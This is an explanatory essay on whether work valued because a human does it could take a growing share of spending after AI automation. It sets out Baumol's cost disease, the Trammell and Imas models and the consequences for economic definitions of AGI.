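In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how some services become more expensive because other things become easier to make, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a factory worker makes 10 mugs a day and earns the same as a violinist, so a day of the violinist's time costs about as much as 10 mugs. Better equipment then lets the factory worker make 100 mugs a day. Factory pay rises, and orchestras have to match it or lose their players. The violinist plays no faster, but a day of the violinist's time now costs about as much as 100 mugs.

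Whether people spend more on violinists as the price rises depends on how much they cut back. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, *s*. If the price of human work rises by 1% relative to everything else, people buy about *s*% less of it relative to everything else.

Suppose *s* is constant and the relative price of human work rises by a factor of $r$. The relative amount that people buy falls by a factor of $r^s$, but each unit costs $r$ times as much, so

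$$\frac{\text{new spending ratio}}{\text{old spending ratio}} = r^{1-s}$$

where the spending ratio is spending on human-provenance work divided by spending on everything else. The table starts with human-provenance work at 5% of spending, a ratio of 5 to 95, and raises its relative price 1,000-fold:

| *s* | Relative amount bought | Spending ratio | New share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls 32-fold | Rises 32-fold | 62% |
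| 0.8 | Falls 250-fold | Rises 4-fold | 17% |
| 1 | Falls 1,000-fold | Unchanged | 5% |
| 1.2 | Falls 4,000-fold | Falls 4-fold | 1.3% |
| 2 | Falls 1,000,000-fold | Falls 1,000-fold | 0.005% |

A 1,000-fold rise would take about 140 years at 5% a year, or 26 years at 30% a year. After a rise that large, human-provenance work would account for about a sixth of all spending if *s* were 0.8, and almost none if *s* were 1.2.

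The experiments on prints, stories and games don't measure *s*, because they tested one item at a time at today's prices. *s* covers switching to anything else people might buy, so it isn't necessarily low even for soccer or a sacrament, where no machine version will do. A fan who would never watch robots play soccer might still give up an expensive season ticket and spend the money on video games.

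Full automation would also remove part of Baumol's mechanism. The violinist's pay rises because the violinist could work in a factory instead, and a fully automated factory would not offer that job. Human work would then become relatively expensive only if people wanted more of it than workers could supply, and displaced workers who took up that work would hold its price down.

### How can work that nobody needs take most of the income?

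Trammell's essay on labor as a luxury has a simple example in which scarcity alone makes human work expensive. People get utility, a measure of how well off they are, from machine-made goods ($K$) and human work ($L$):

$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

Machine-made goods can add at most 10 units of value, however plentiful they are, and human work can add at most 1. The first small amount of machine-made goods is also worth ten times as much as the first small amount of human work. Trammell chose these numbers to show that the result doesn't depend on a strong preference for human work.

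Machines can multiply, but each person has only so many hours to work, so $L$ stays fixed, here at 1. In a competitive market, relative prices match how much people value a little more of each good, or its marginal utility. This is $10e^{-K}$ for machine-made goods and $e^{-L}$ for human work. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives total spending on each good, and the part that goes to human work is the labor share, the fraction of income paid to workers:

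| $K$ | Value of a little more machine-made goods | Value of a little more human work | Relative price of human work | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 810 | 99% |

At $K=5$, for example, spending on machine-made goods is 5 × 0.067, or about 0.34, and spending on human work is 1 × 0.37. Human work therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the total.

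In the last row, people spend 99% of their income on human work because they already have so many machine-made goods that more would be almost worthless to them. They value human work no more than they do in the first row, and they could lose all of it and still keep 94% of their utility.

In this example, *s* falls from 1 when $K$ is 1 to about 0.1 when $K$ is 10, because people are running out of uses for more machine-made goods. An estimate of *s* from today's economy could therefore be a poor guide to its value after automation.

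The result depends on the ceiling of 10. Trammell shows that any such ceiling would eventually push the labor share toward 100%, as long as the amount of human work stays fixed. In general, spending on machine-made goods falls relative to spending on human work if doubling the quantity of those goods cuts their marginal utility by more than half. Trammell doubts this will happen in practice, partly because new inventions could keep raising the ceiling.

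### Why do standard growth models miss this?

In a standard growth model, workers and machines together produce a single quantity called output, which people either consume or turn into new machines. Consuming one unit less always yields one more unit of machinery. Under that assumption, workers can keep a large share of income only if a shortage of labor limits all production, including the production of machines.

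Trammell finds this implausible once robots can build robots. Concertgoers may want a human pianist, but few will care whether a human mined the metal for the piano strings. If a shortage of workers did slow the production of machines, it would also slow the growth in machine-made goods that makes human work relatively scarce.

Trammell solves this by treating the production of capital goods, such as robots, separately from the production of what people consume. Robots can build more robots without human help, so their number grows quickly. Human work limits only what people consume, where it can still become very expensive. The assumption that machinery's price stays constant was already doubtful, since machinery and other capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods in recent decades.

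### Keeping some tasks for people

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy with a single kind of output but allow for tasks that people never hand over to machines. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine would need for each, and automation starts with the tasks that need the least. If automation reaches the tasks that need the most, a worker can earn no more than a machine doing the same work, and wages collapse.

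In the "bout of automation" scenario, AI takes over a large fraction of tasks within a few years, but a long tail of tasks remains unautomated, for example for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse at first and start to recover around year nine.

The recovery depends on the number of machines per worker. Suppose machines can do 95% of tasks, people keep the other 5%, and one unit of machinery does as much as one worker. With fewer than 19 units of machinery per worker (95 divided by 5), there are more workers than the human tasks need. Some workers must do tasks that machines can also do, which holds everyone's wage down to the cost of renting one unit of machinery. Once there are more than 19 units per worker, everyone can work on the human tasks and wages rise.

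With the elasticity of substitution between tasks that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, 0.5, the labor share in this example would grow as follows:

| Units of machinery per worker | Labor share |
|---|---|
| 19 | 5% |
| 100 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 73% |

People do the same 5% of tasks in every row. As in Baumol's account, their work takes a larger share of spending because everything else has become more plentiful.

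Korinek and Suh apply this to what they call "nostalgic jobs", which society keeps for humans although machines could do them, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep rising even after full automation became technically possible. However, in a simulation where a government slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. That may overstate the loss, because the model treats human and machine work as equally good. If people prefer a human priest, a robot priest's sermons are worth less to them than they are in the model.

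A bigger weakness is that every task in the model is essential to all production. A shortage of engineers could plausibly hold back the whole economy if people kept control of a few engineering tasks, but a shortage of priests wouldn't stop anyone from making cars. The model therefore fits Trammell's description of a standard growth model, and it probably exaggerates how much a few nostalgic jobs could raise wages.

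### The income effect

Automation could also increase spending on human work by making people richer. The income elasticity of a good is the percentage by which demand for it rises when income rises by 1% and prices stay the same. Economists call a good a luxury if its income elasticity is above 1, and a necessity if it is below 1. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives the examples of cars and fridges, which households don't necessarily buy more of as they get richer, and health care, which has an income elasticity above 1.

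If human-provenance work starts at 5% of spending and income rises tenfold, its new share depends on its income elasticity:

| Income elasticity | Share after income rises tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 8% |
| 1.5 | 16% |
| 2 | 50% |

These figures assume that the elasticity stays constant, which can't last forever if it is above 1, because the share would eventually pass 100%.

Human work is a luxury in Trammell's example too. Suppose there are five units of machine-made goods and one unit of human work per person, and nearly everyone has the same budget. Someone with less than about 38% of the usual budget buys no human work, because machine-made goods are still a better use of the money. The typical person spends about half their budget on human work, and an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths.

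Many growth models rule this out by assuming homothetic preferences, which means that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions. This assumption makes it easier to add up everyone's consumption, but it excludes luxuries, which take up a larger share of people's spending as they get richer.

### What happened when countries got richer?

Economies have already shifted from farming to manufacturing to services. In the United States, about 40% of workers were in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2% are now, although farms produce much more food. Both mechanisms could have contributed to this shift, since food became cheaper and people had more money to spend on other things.

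Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, try to separate the two. They use data from 39 countries since the Second World War, as well as household surveys from the United States and India. In their model, the ratio of spending on two sectors is

$$\frac{S_1}{S_2} = k\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1-s} C^{(1-s)(e_1-e_2)}$$

where $S$ is spending on each sector, $p$ is its price, $C$ is the overall level of consumption and $k$ is a constant. The numbers $e_1$ and $e_2$ control how demand for each sector responds as people get richer. The price term is the same as in the earlier formula, and the last term adds the income effect. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are equal, the last term equals 1 and only prices matter.

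The researchers estimate that *s* is about 0.57 across countries and 0.26 among US households. Both are below 1, so a sector whose relative price rises takes a larger share of spending. For the average US household, they estimate an income elasticity of 0.37 for food eaten at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services.

They conclude that income effects account for over 73% of the shift in employment between sectors that their model predicts within countries. Imas gives the figure as over 75%. The 73% comes from comparing services with manufacturing, where price changes alone account for 27% of the predicted variation and income changes alone for 84%. These shares add up to more than 100% because prices and incomes tend to change together. Attributing all of the overlap to prices leaves 73% for income, which is therefore a cautious estimate. For agriculture compared with manufacturing,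 income accounts for 98%.

However, these are percentages of what the model predicts, and the model captures only 57% of the total variation in employment in services relative to manufacturing. An earlier study of US data by the economist Timo Boppart found that price and income effects were about equally important. Comin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Boppart's model, in which people respond less and less to the price of services as the economy grows.

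Services are also a much broader category than human-provenance work. In the US household data, they include housing, utilities and television subscriptions as well as health care and restaurant meals. A household that moves to a bigger apartment spends more on services without buying any more human attention. If human-provenance work had the same income elasticity as US services (1.20), a tenfold rise in income would increase its share of spending from 5% to only about 8%. Its elasticity would have to be much higher for the income effect alone to make it a large part of the economy.

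A good can also stop being a luxury as people get richer. Comin and colleagues estimate that in 2000, manufactured goods were a luxury in Tanzania, with an income elasticity of 1.15, but a necessity in the Netherlands, at 0.95. Human care might similarly be a luxury for people who can barely afford it and a necessity for people who already have plenty.

### Imas's relational economy

Imas combines the two mechanisms in an argument about AI. When AI automates the production of ordinary goods, their prices fall, and people can buy the same things with less of their income. They spend some of the rest on things that richer people tend to want. If many of these things are in the relational sector, where human involvement is part of the value, spending and jobs move there. The price effect adds to this shift because relational services stay expensive while other things get cheaper.

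Spending could shift toward relational work even if machines were equally good at it. A therapist's job would survive because clients wanted a person, and as clients got richer, they would spend more on therapists.

The argument works only if relational goods have a high income elasticity. Imas thinks they do because people want things partly because others want them and can't have them, an idea associated with the French thinker René Girard. That desire is harder to satisfy than the desire for food. In the experiments, people offered about twice as much for a product when others couldn't get it. This supports the claim that people value having what others can't, but it doesn't show that the effect grows as people get richer.

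Imas uses the 2022 US Consumer Expenditure Survey to compare spending across income levels. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer similarly found that richer households spend relatively more on goods and services that take a lot of labor to produce. But diners may be paying for better food, and parents for a degree that leads to a better job. Their spending passes the provenance test only if they would pay less for the same meal or degree from a machine.

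Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut back on staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had encouraged customers to stay. A note loses its charm if a machine writes it, but ceramic cups and better seats don't require human baristas. Customers may also have disliked the earlier automation because the service was worse.

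Imas doesn't claim that workers as a group will keep their present share of income. The claim is that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, and that labor's share won't fall to zero. These invented figures, for a national income of 100, show how the relational sector could grow while the labor share fell:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the relational sector | 20 | 35 |
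| Wages in the relational sector | 15 | 25 |
| Wages in the rest of the economy | 45 | 5 |
| Labor share | 60% | 30% |

The relational sector grows by three-quarters, and its workers earn a larger share of national income. Labor's total share of national income still halves because wages almost disappear in other sectors.

Imas also thinks that demand for relational goods could help prevent an economic collapse. If automation took away most people's wages and the owners of the machines already had everything they wanted, total spending could fall. But if the owners still wanted exclusive, human-made things, they would keep spending, and some of that money would go to workers. This is most plausible in rich countries. Imas is more worried about developing countries, many of which rely on selling ordinary goods to richer ones.

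Trammell pointed out in a comment on the essay that the model in Imas's accompanying technical note doesn't include the new kinds of goods that AI might invent. If rich people preferred some of those goods to human attention, they could spend their extra income on those goods instead.

### Ben Thompson's case for human-made content

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, also expects demand for human work to survive. He wrote *AI and the Human Condition* in reply to an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a future in which machines do all the work and their owners receive nearly all the income. Thompson argues that even then, "humans will still want humans", and that this would create paid work.

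Part of the argument is that people care about who made something. Thompson thinks a podcast is interesting because a particular person is speaking, even when that person hesitates or gets a fact wrong. Thompson also expects plentiful AI art to make human art more valuable. In courtship, a perfect gift from a robot factory wouldn't impress anyone, so people would look for unusual things made by humans.

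Thompson also argues that people want to share what they watch and read. A chatbot gives each user a different answer, whereas thousands of people can hear the same podcast and talk about it. This is a good reason to doubt that personalized AI content will replace everything else, but a weaker reason to expect human-made content to survive, because a studio could release one AI-made film to everybody and audiences could discuss it as they do films now.

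The essay's evidence on actual demand is thin. Thompson notes that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated videos, had dropped to 59th place in Apple's App Store, behind at least ten social apps built around people. But an app can fall in the rankings for many reasons, and downloads don't measure spending. Thompson, who sells a newsletter and podcasts, also admits that this optimism may be self-interested.

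Thompson's point about architecture conflicts with the price effect. Builders could once spend thousands of person-years on a cathedral because labor was cheap, and Thompson suggests that automation might make labor cheap enough for people to create such beauty again. But Baumol's mechanism requires human work to become more expensive relative to other things. If human work became cheaper, people might commission many more hand-carved buildings, though with *s* below 1 they would spend a smaller share of their income on them.

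## What could keep its share small?

Philip Trammell devised the example in which people end up spending 99% of their income on human work, but he doesn't expect it to come true. Most of the Forethought essay argues that labor's share of income will probably approach zero. By then machines could do all work except the kind valued because a human does it. That kind would make up nearly all paid work, so its share of the economy would be about as small as labor's.

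This forecast is about labor's share of total income, and Trammell takes no position on whether wages will rise. Wages could rise a great deal while labor's share falls, if total income rises faster. Trammell allows that the share might settle at a low level, such as 5%, or that a few star entertainers might earn most of what remains.

### Other things stay scarce too

In Trammell's example, human work becomes expensive because it is the only thing machines can't multiply. In reality, machines also can't multiply land, minerals, natural beaches, historical artifacts, or clear flight paths for private jets. Patents and copyrights also keep some goods scarce.

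Other goods in fixed supply, such as land, would compete with human work for the same spending. Suppose people value land exactly as much as human work, and the supply of both stays fixed while an extra unit of machine-made goods becomes almost worthless. Land and human work would then each receive half of all spending. If there were nine such goods instead of just land, human work would receive a tenth.

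Scarcity of other resources therefore limits the share of human work but doesn't push it to zero. Imas concedes in a footnote that land, energy and computing power may absorb a lot of income.

Land is also less certain to keep human work's share small than it seems. Korinek notes that land was far more valuable relative to other things before the Industrial Revolution than it is now, and that high land prices led people to build skyscrapers. But the same could happen to human work, because people may also find ways to use less of it when it is expensive.

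### Contests can absorb any amount of machine effort

In a lawsuit, a war or an advertising campaign, success depends on how much effort you make compared with your rivals. Having more machines doesn't satisfy anyone, because their rivals have more too.

Suppose two companies in a lawsuit each use 100 hours of AI legal work, so a 1% advantage takes one extra hour. If both later use 1,000 hours, the same advantage takes 10 extra hours. If the advantage is worth as much as before, each hour is now worth a tenth as much, and total spending on legal work stays the same. Trammell treats this as a natural middle case, which would stop human work from taking nearly all spending without driving its share to zero.

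The share of spending could then fall or rise. A judge may eventually have heard every argument worth making, after which more legal work is useless and its share of spending falls. But if the larger army almost always wins, an extra robot soldier stays valuable no matter how many there already are, and military spending could grow without limit relative to everything else.

Rivals in a contest like this have good reason to agree on limits, as countries do in arms treaties. Courts also limit the length of legal filings. War is probably the most worrying case, because nobody can reliably enforce a limit on both sides.

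### What if some people never have enough?

Trammell's example assumes that everyone eventually has as many machine-made goods as they can use. Some people might always have a use for more, such as those who want to live for thousands of years, or philanthropists who believe that more happy beings always make the world better and could use machines to create happy artificial minds.

Suppose everyone in the example could always put another unit of machinery to a use like this, worth 0.1 to them. The value of a little more machinery would then never fall below 0.1, while a little more human work would still be worth 0.37. Labor's share would be 27% instead of 99% with 10 units of machinery per person, 3.5% with 100, and 0.4% with 1,000.

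A few people who always want more capital might be enough to keep labor's share small. They save more than others, so they gradually come to own more of the economy and have more influence on what it produces. Trammell expects some kinds of competition for status to have the same effect. A rich person can show off with a large human staff, but also with a rocket company or a high place on the list of the world's richest people. In principle, two people competing to be the richer one could drive labor's share to zero.

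In a June 2026 podcast with Imas and Trammell, Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Imas replied that rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and many eventually built libraries. If capital became so plentiful that it earned little, they would also have less reason to keep investing.

Trammell answered that fortunes used to break up because their owners died, and their heirs squandered the money or foundations spent it. Much longer lives could end that pattern. The outcome is hard to forecast because it depends as much on the tastes of a handful of people and on future taxes as on economics.

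### Human services take time

All the arguments so far are about money, but many human services also use up the buyer's time. Trammell illustrates this with a second formula for how well off someone is:

$$u = (1-L)\,N(1-e^{-K}) + L$$

Here $L$ is the fraction of a person's time spent on human services, and the rest goes to machine-made experiences. $K$ is the quantity of machinery and $N$ is its quality. Time with a human is always worth 1, while time with machines is worth $N(1-e^{-K})$. Once time with machines is worth more than 1, the person is better off spending all their time that way, so they buy no human services.

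| Quality of machine experiences, $N$ | Quantity of machinery, $K$, above which people buy no human services |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | None, however large |
| 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.11 |

This condition doesn't depend on the price of human services. When it holds, people would turn down even free ones, because using them takes time away from something better. Trammell thinks that rich people who prefer Waymo's driverless taxis wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free. Appetite and space at home are limited too, so a human-cooked dinner can leave no room for a better one, and a handmade chair can take the place of a more comfortable one.

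The formula exaggerates the effect, though, because it treats the tenth hour with a human as worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that time with humans is worth $\sqrt{L}$, so that the first few minutes are worth the most. If machine time is worth 1, someone awake for 16 hours a day would spend 4 of them on human services. This falls to 1 hour if machine time is worth 2, and to about 2 minutes if it is worth 10, so human services would lose most of their customers' time but not all of it.

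Trammell's argument is most convincing for entertainment, because people at a concert can't spend that evening on anything else. It is weaker for goods like bags, since a hand-stitched bag takes no more time to use than a machine-stitched one. People who no longer had jobs would also have perhaps eight more hours a day to fill.

### The rising price of insisting on a human

Korinek argues that as AI improves, people who want an authentic human connection will have to give up more and more "super-human service quality" to get it, so demand for human therapists and childcare providers may decline.

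A family could value having a human carer as much as ever and still switch to a robot once robots became good enough. Rising incomes would make this less likely, since a richer family might be willing to give up more to keep a human carer.

Buyers may often not have to choose between a machine's skill and a human's company. In the conversation with Patel, Imas described a doctor's job in which machines do everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient. Childcare is harder to split this way because so much of the work is being with the child.

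Korinek's point also has little force in sport, since a faster robot isn't a better substitute for a human sprinter.

### New things to spend money on

Trammell's most general argument is that people keep inventing new things to buy. In the year 1000, Mongolians produced things like horses, cheese and yurts. An economist there could have predicted that people would eventually have enough of these and spend nearly all their income on singers, because a song would always take the same amount of labor. A thousand years later, Mongolians still spend almost nothing on singers, and they buy cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

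Trammell expresses this by letting the ceiling on what machine-made goods can offer, $N$, rise over time:

$$u = N(1-e^{-K/N}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

The table compares a fixed ceiling of 10 with one that rises in step with the quantity of machine-made goods. Human work stays at one unit per person throughout.

| Machine-made goods, $K$ | Labor share if $N$ stays at 10 | Labor share if $N$ rises with $K$ |
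|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

People feel the same way about human work in both columns, so the forecast depends almost entirely on whether inventors, who may be AIs by then, can keep finding machine-made things that people want.

A product can lose market share even if nobody else can legally copy it. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today. The company could limit supply to keep its profits high, which workers as a group can't do. It still lost share because other firms developed new sodas, which could win over some of its customers without tasting exactly like Coke.

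New uses don't always keep up with supply. Patel noted that the number of transistors in the world has grown about a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. But renting an H100, a chip widely used for AI, now costs more than it did three years ago, because better AI models let people do more valuable things with it.

This history is an unreliable guide to what will happen to human work because, as Trammell admits, labor has been the main exception to it. Nobody found good substitutes for nurses, teachers or hairdressers, because machines couldn't do what they do. We therefore have little experience of what happens when a machine can do the job and the only difference is that no human performs it.

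The Mongolian example also leaves out recordings. One singer can now reach millions of people, so spending on singers is low partly because hearing one has become cheap, and the low spending doesn't show that people lost interest in human voices.

New goods can also involve people. Imas notes that six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940, and expects many new kinds of human service. Someone who wants to watch a human win at chess can't get exactly that from a new machine-made product, though they may choose to do something else instead. Trammell grants that even a "quintillion-dollar effort" might not produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen.

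### Hubmer's race between preferences and technology

The last few decades are a partial test of whether richer people's tastes can outweigh new technology. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, argues that economic growth should have raised labor's share of income, because richer US households spend relatively more on labor-intensive goods and services. Instead, the share was fairly stable until about 1980 and then fell.

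In the 2018 draft of the same paper, Hubmer traces the wages and profits behind 362 goods and services through their whole supply chains. He estimates that labor's share fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007, with the fall concentrated in goods whose production uses a lot of equipment. Equipment prices fell relative to consumer goods prices by about 3% a year before 1982 and about 6% a year afterward. In response, firms replaced so much labor with the cheaper equipment that equipment's share of their costs rose. Richer households' spending on labor-intensive goods offset this only until the early 1980s.

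Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, found that by 2022 the US labor share had reached its lowest level since the Great Depression. Imas is less sure there has been a long decline, and mentioned research suggesting that the decline disappears under consistent accounting rules.

Trammell takes Hubmer's results as evidence that technology can outweigh the tendency of richer people to buy more human work, while Imas takes them as evidence that spending can shift toward labor-intensive services even as labor's total share falls.

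But richer households may be paying for quality rather than for a human. If so, the tendency that Hubmer found would weaken once machines did the work equally well. The study shows that technology has outweighed this tendency before, but we can't tell from it how strong the preference for humans will be when there is a good alternative.

### A falling share might not reach zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that the labor share can fall to zero only if machines are interchangeable with people in every task or capital keeps growing forever relative to labor. Albrecht was replying to an earlier essay by Trammell and Patel, not to the one on human-intrinsic goods.

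Capital will keep growing only if investors earn enough to make saving worthwhile. Albrecht suggests that savers want around 3% to 5% a year, on top of what their equipment loses in value. Rapid progress makes that loss larger. If better chips make today's chips lose 40% of their value within a year, today's chips have to earn about 45% that year to be a good investment. Shortages of land or energy could also lower returns. Labor's share might then stop falling at 30% or 40%.

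Albrecht acknowledges that these limits may not hold, because robots that build robots could make capital much cheaper to replace. But labor's share could fall without falling to zero, and even if it halved, human-provenance work could still be several times its present size.

### Machines don't want human baristas

Patel raised a different problem on the podcast, asking whether the human part of the economy would become a smaller and smaller share. He reasoned that only people want a human barista or ballerina, and they will spend some of their income on each other and some on machine-made goods, while the machines that build factories and do research won't spend anything on ballerinas.

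Trade between machines doesn't have this effect by itself, because GDP counts only final goods and investment. If one robot factory buys parts from another, the parts count only as part of the finished product. Patel's point therefore depends on how much of the economy's output owners reinvest. Suppose output is 100 and people consume 80, half of which is human work. Then human work makes up 40% of the economy. If the owners respond to fast growth by reinvesting 90 and consuming only 10, that share falls to 5%, even though half of consumption is still human work.

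Trammell noted that the price of robots could fall faster than their numbers grow. Even a huge increase in the number of new robots might then not make investment a larger part of the economy.

Patel's argument would be much stronger if AIs could own property and make their own purchases. Imas said there was no reason to expect an independent AI to prefer dealing with humans.

### Would a preference for humans limit growth?

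Some people argue instead that if people insist on humans for some tasks, a shortage of humans might hold back the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, judge it "very unlikely" that this would prevent explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year.

Their calculation assumes that people want humans for a fraction $f$ of tasks, that machines supply unlimited amounts of everything else, and that all workers move into the human tasks. With an elasticity of substitution $s$ below 1, output grows by a factor of

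$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-s)}$$

This gives the following increases in output:

| Tasks for which people want a human | $s$ = 0.83 | $s$ = 0.71 | $s$ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million times | 36,000 times | 89 times |
| 10% | 1 million times | 3,200 times | 32 times |
| 25% | 4,100 times | 130 times | 8 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu think 5% to 10% of tasks and an elasticity of about 0.7 are realistic values, which would let output grow by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 10,000. Even the smallest increase in the table would count as explosive growth if it happened within about eight years. They add that energy use and military strength could grow explosively even if GDP didn't, and that AIs might become consumers who don't care whether a human does the work.

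This is a good answer to the claim about growth, but it doesn't support Trammell's forecast. In the table's extreme case, everything except human work is almost free, so people spend nearly all their income on human work. An economy could grow thousands of times larger and still have a very high labor share.

### Where do Imas and Trammell disagree?

Imas ends *What will be scarce?* with a reply to Trammell, who answered in the comments. They disagree partly about what the very rich buy. Imas points out that billionaires can afford almost anything, yet they buy handmade clothes and art, eat food prepared by hand, and spend much of their time seeking attention from other people. If everyone becomes richer, other people may want the same things.

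Trammell objected that this ignores goods nobody has invented yet. You couldn't learn how an American earning $40,000 in 2026 spends money by studying someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England. The medieval rich had servants and musicians, while the American has a car and a phone. Imas replied that the medieval rich couldn't choose mass-produced alternatives, but today's rich can, and they still choose human work.

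That reply works for clothes, since machines already make excellent clothes. It works less well for cooks, nannies and therapists, because until recently the rich had no machine that could do those jobs well. Their spending on human staff may mostly reflect the quality of the service, so billionaires' budgets can't settle the question yet.

They also disagree about the decline of artisans. Trammell argues that people have become hundreds of times richer since the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers, so getting richer evidently isn't enough. Imas thinks factories replaced artisans because most households were poor and needed a cheap shirt or chair, and that people may start paying for the human element again once such things cost very little.

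If Imas is right, we should already see signs of this in rich countries, where a machine-made mug costs a few minutes' wages. The signs are weak so far. Craft artists earn only about 0.002% of US wages, and counting the self-employed wouldn't make crafts a large industry. Imas would answer that performers and artisans are the wrong place to look, because most of the relational sector is in care, education and hospitality. Those sectors have grown, but mostly while machines couldn't do the same work.

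Imas wrote that Trammell's question concerned the distant limit, when capital has accumulated and new machine-made goods have multiplied, while Imas's was where spending and jobs go in rich countries as AI makes ordinary goods cheap. Trammell replied that new goods will appear during that period too, so the two essays seem to answer the same question differently. Imas then accepted that the essay had overstated the difference, and said they really disagreed about whether new goods would outweigh the shift toward relational work.

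Even so, both could be right at different times. Human work could take a growing share of spending for decades while ordinary goods get cheaper, then lose that share as AIs invent better things to buy.

### What would tell the two forecasts apart?

Imas says that economists lack most of the data they need. One useful study would ask people what they would pay for a service that machines perform entirely, and for the same service with a human doing one part of it. Repeating this as machines improve would show whether the provenance premium survives. Other evidence would come from how people actually spend their money and time:

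| What to watch | If Imas is right | If Trammell is right |
|---|---|---|
| Services where machines are better and cheaper | Many customers keep paying for a human | Humans keep only a small niche, even among the rich |
| Spending as incomes rise | Human services take a growing share | New machine-made goods take most of the extra money |
| Leisure time | Time spent on human services holds up | People spend more of it on machine-made experiences |
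| Total spending on computing | Levels off as people run out of new uses | Keeps growing as a share of the economy |
| The largest fortunes | Owners spend more on consumption | Owners reinvest nearly everything |

Early results could be misleading. Spending on human services could rise over the next few years and Trammell's forecast could still be right, if the most attractive new goods take longer to invent. A fall in labor's share would be consistent with both forecasts.

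Taxis will probably provide some of the first evidence, because driverless cars already compete with human drivers. But few people take a taxi for the driver's company, so we wouldn't learn much if driverless cars replaced human drivers. Childcare would be a much better test. Trammell's forecast would look much less likely if most parents who could afford a human carer still hired one after robots had looked after children safely and well for ten years at half the price.

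## What happens if a definition counts such work?

If a definition of AGI counts work valued because a human performs it, whether an AI qualifies could depend on whether Imas or Trammell is right about future spending. An AI could qualify one year and no longer qualify 20 years later without getting worse.

### Why count it?

People use economic definitions of AGI partly because they want to know what AI will do to jobs and income. Suppose machines outperform people at everything except human-provenance work. If that work is 5% of all spending, few people will be able to live on their wages. If it is 62%, workers may still earn more than the owners of the machines. Under a definition that counts this work, machines cover 95% of the first economy and 38% of the second. Under one that leaves it out, they cover 100% of both, so someone who saw only that figure couldn't tell the two economies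 apart.

Counting such work is also the plainest reading of OpenAI's Charter, which refers to "economically valuable work". In a market, buyers decide what is valuable. If a couple pays $300 for a singer at their wedding, the singer has done $300 of economically valuable work, even if a recording would have sounded better. Economists count other sales without asking whether the buyers had good reasons for their preferences. If a robot hits every note but no couple will book it, it has hardly outperformed human singers at the job they are paid for.

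Coverage is only an indirect sign of what happens to workers, which weakens this case. People may keep jobs that AI could do better, and coverage doesn't show who owns the machines. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current AI systems are already AGI against several kinds of definition, and found that it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

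Someone who mainly cares about jobs could measure AI's economic effects directly. METR lists definitions based on profits or economic growth, and Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, define thresholds such as "minimal AGI" by how AI transforms the economy. According to a post by Imas, they expect the effects to appear in wages before employment or market structure. Wage data already include singers, so nobody has to decide whether to count them. But if a definition uses a share of valuable work, it's hard to see why the total would exclude a singer's fee.

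### Can AI ever automate all labor?

Trammell argues in the Forethought essay that if human-provenance work counts, the full automation of labor may be impossible by definition. If a concert needs human players to be a concert, robots playing the same music would be supplying something else. Trammell concludes that we should question forecasts of full automation, or even rule it out "from first principles".

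The forecast came from respondents to the AI Impacts survey, who were told to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human. They and Trammell therefore mean different things by full automation, so both could be right.

We also can't conclude much about jobs from ruling out full automation. A single paid choir would be enough to prevent it, even if everyone else lived on income from machines. Trammell can therefore hold that full automation is impossible and still expect labor's share of income to approach zero.

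A definition of AGI that counts work valued because a human performs it, and requires AI to do *all* valuable work, would be useless because no improvement in AI could satisfy it. A definition that requires "most" valuable work could still be satisfied, but only while such work is less than half of the total. If such work makes up a share *h* of the total, AI can do at most 1 − *h*.

### How can the same AI score 95% and 38%?

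Suppose human-provenance work starts at 5% of the value of all work, including work done by machines, and AI comes to outperform humans at the other 95%. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 used earlier, a 1,000-fold rise in the relative price of human-provenance work would raise its share of spending to 62%.

Coverage now depends on the date of the values used to calculate it. Base-year weights are the values of each kind of work at a chosen date before automation changed prices. Current weights are the values on the day someone checks the threshold.

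| Rise in relative price of human work | Its share of spending | Coverage at base-year weights | Coverage at current weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 10-fold | 14% | 95% | 86% |
| 100-fold | 34% | 95% | 66% |
| 361-fold | 50% | 95% | 50% |
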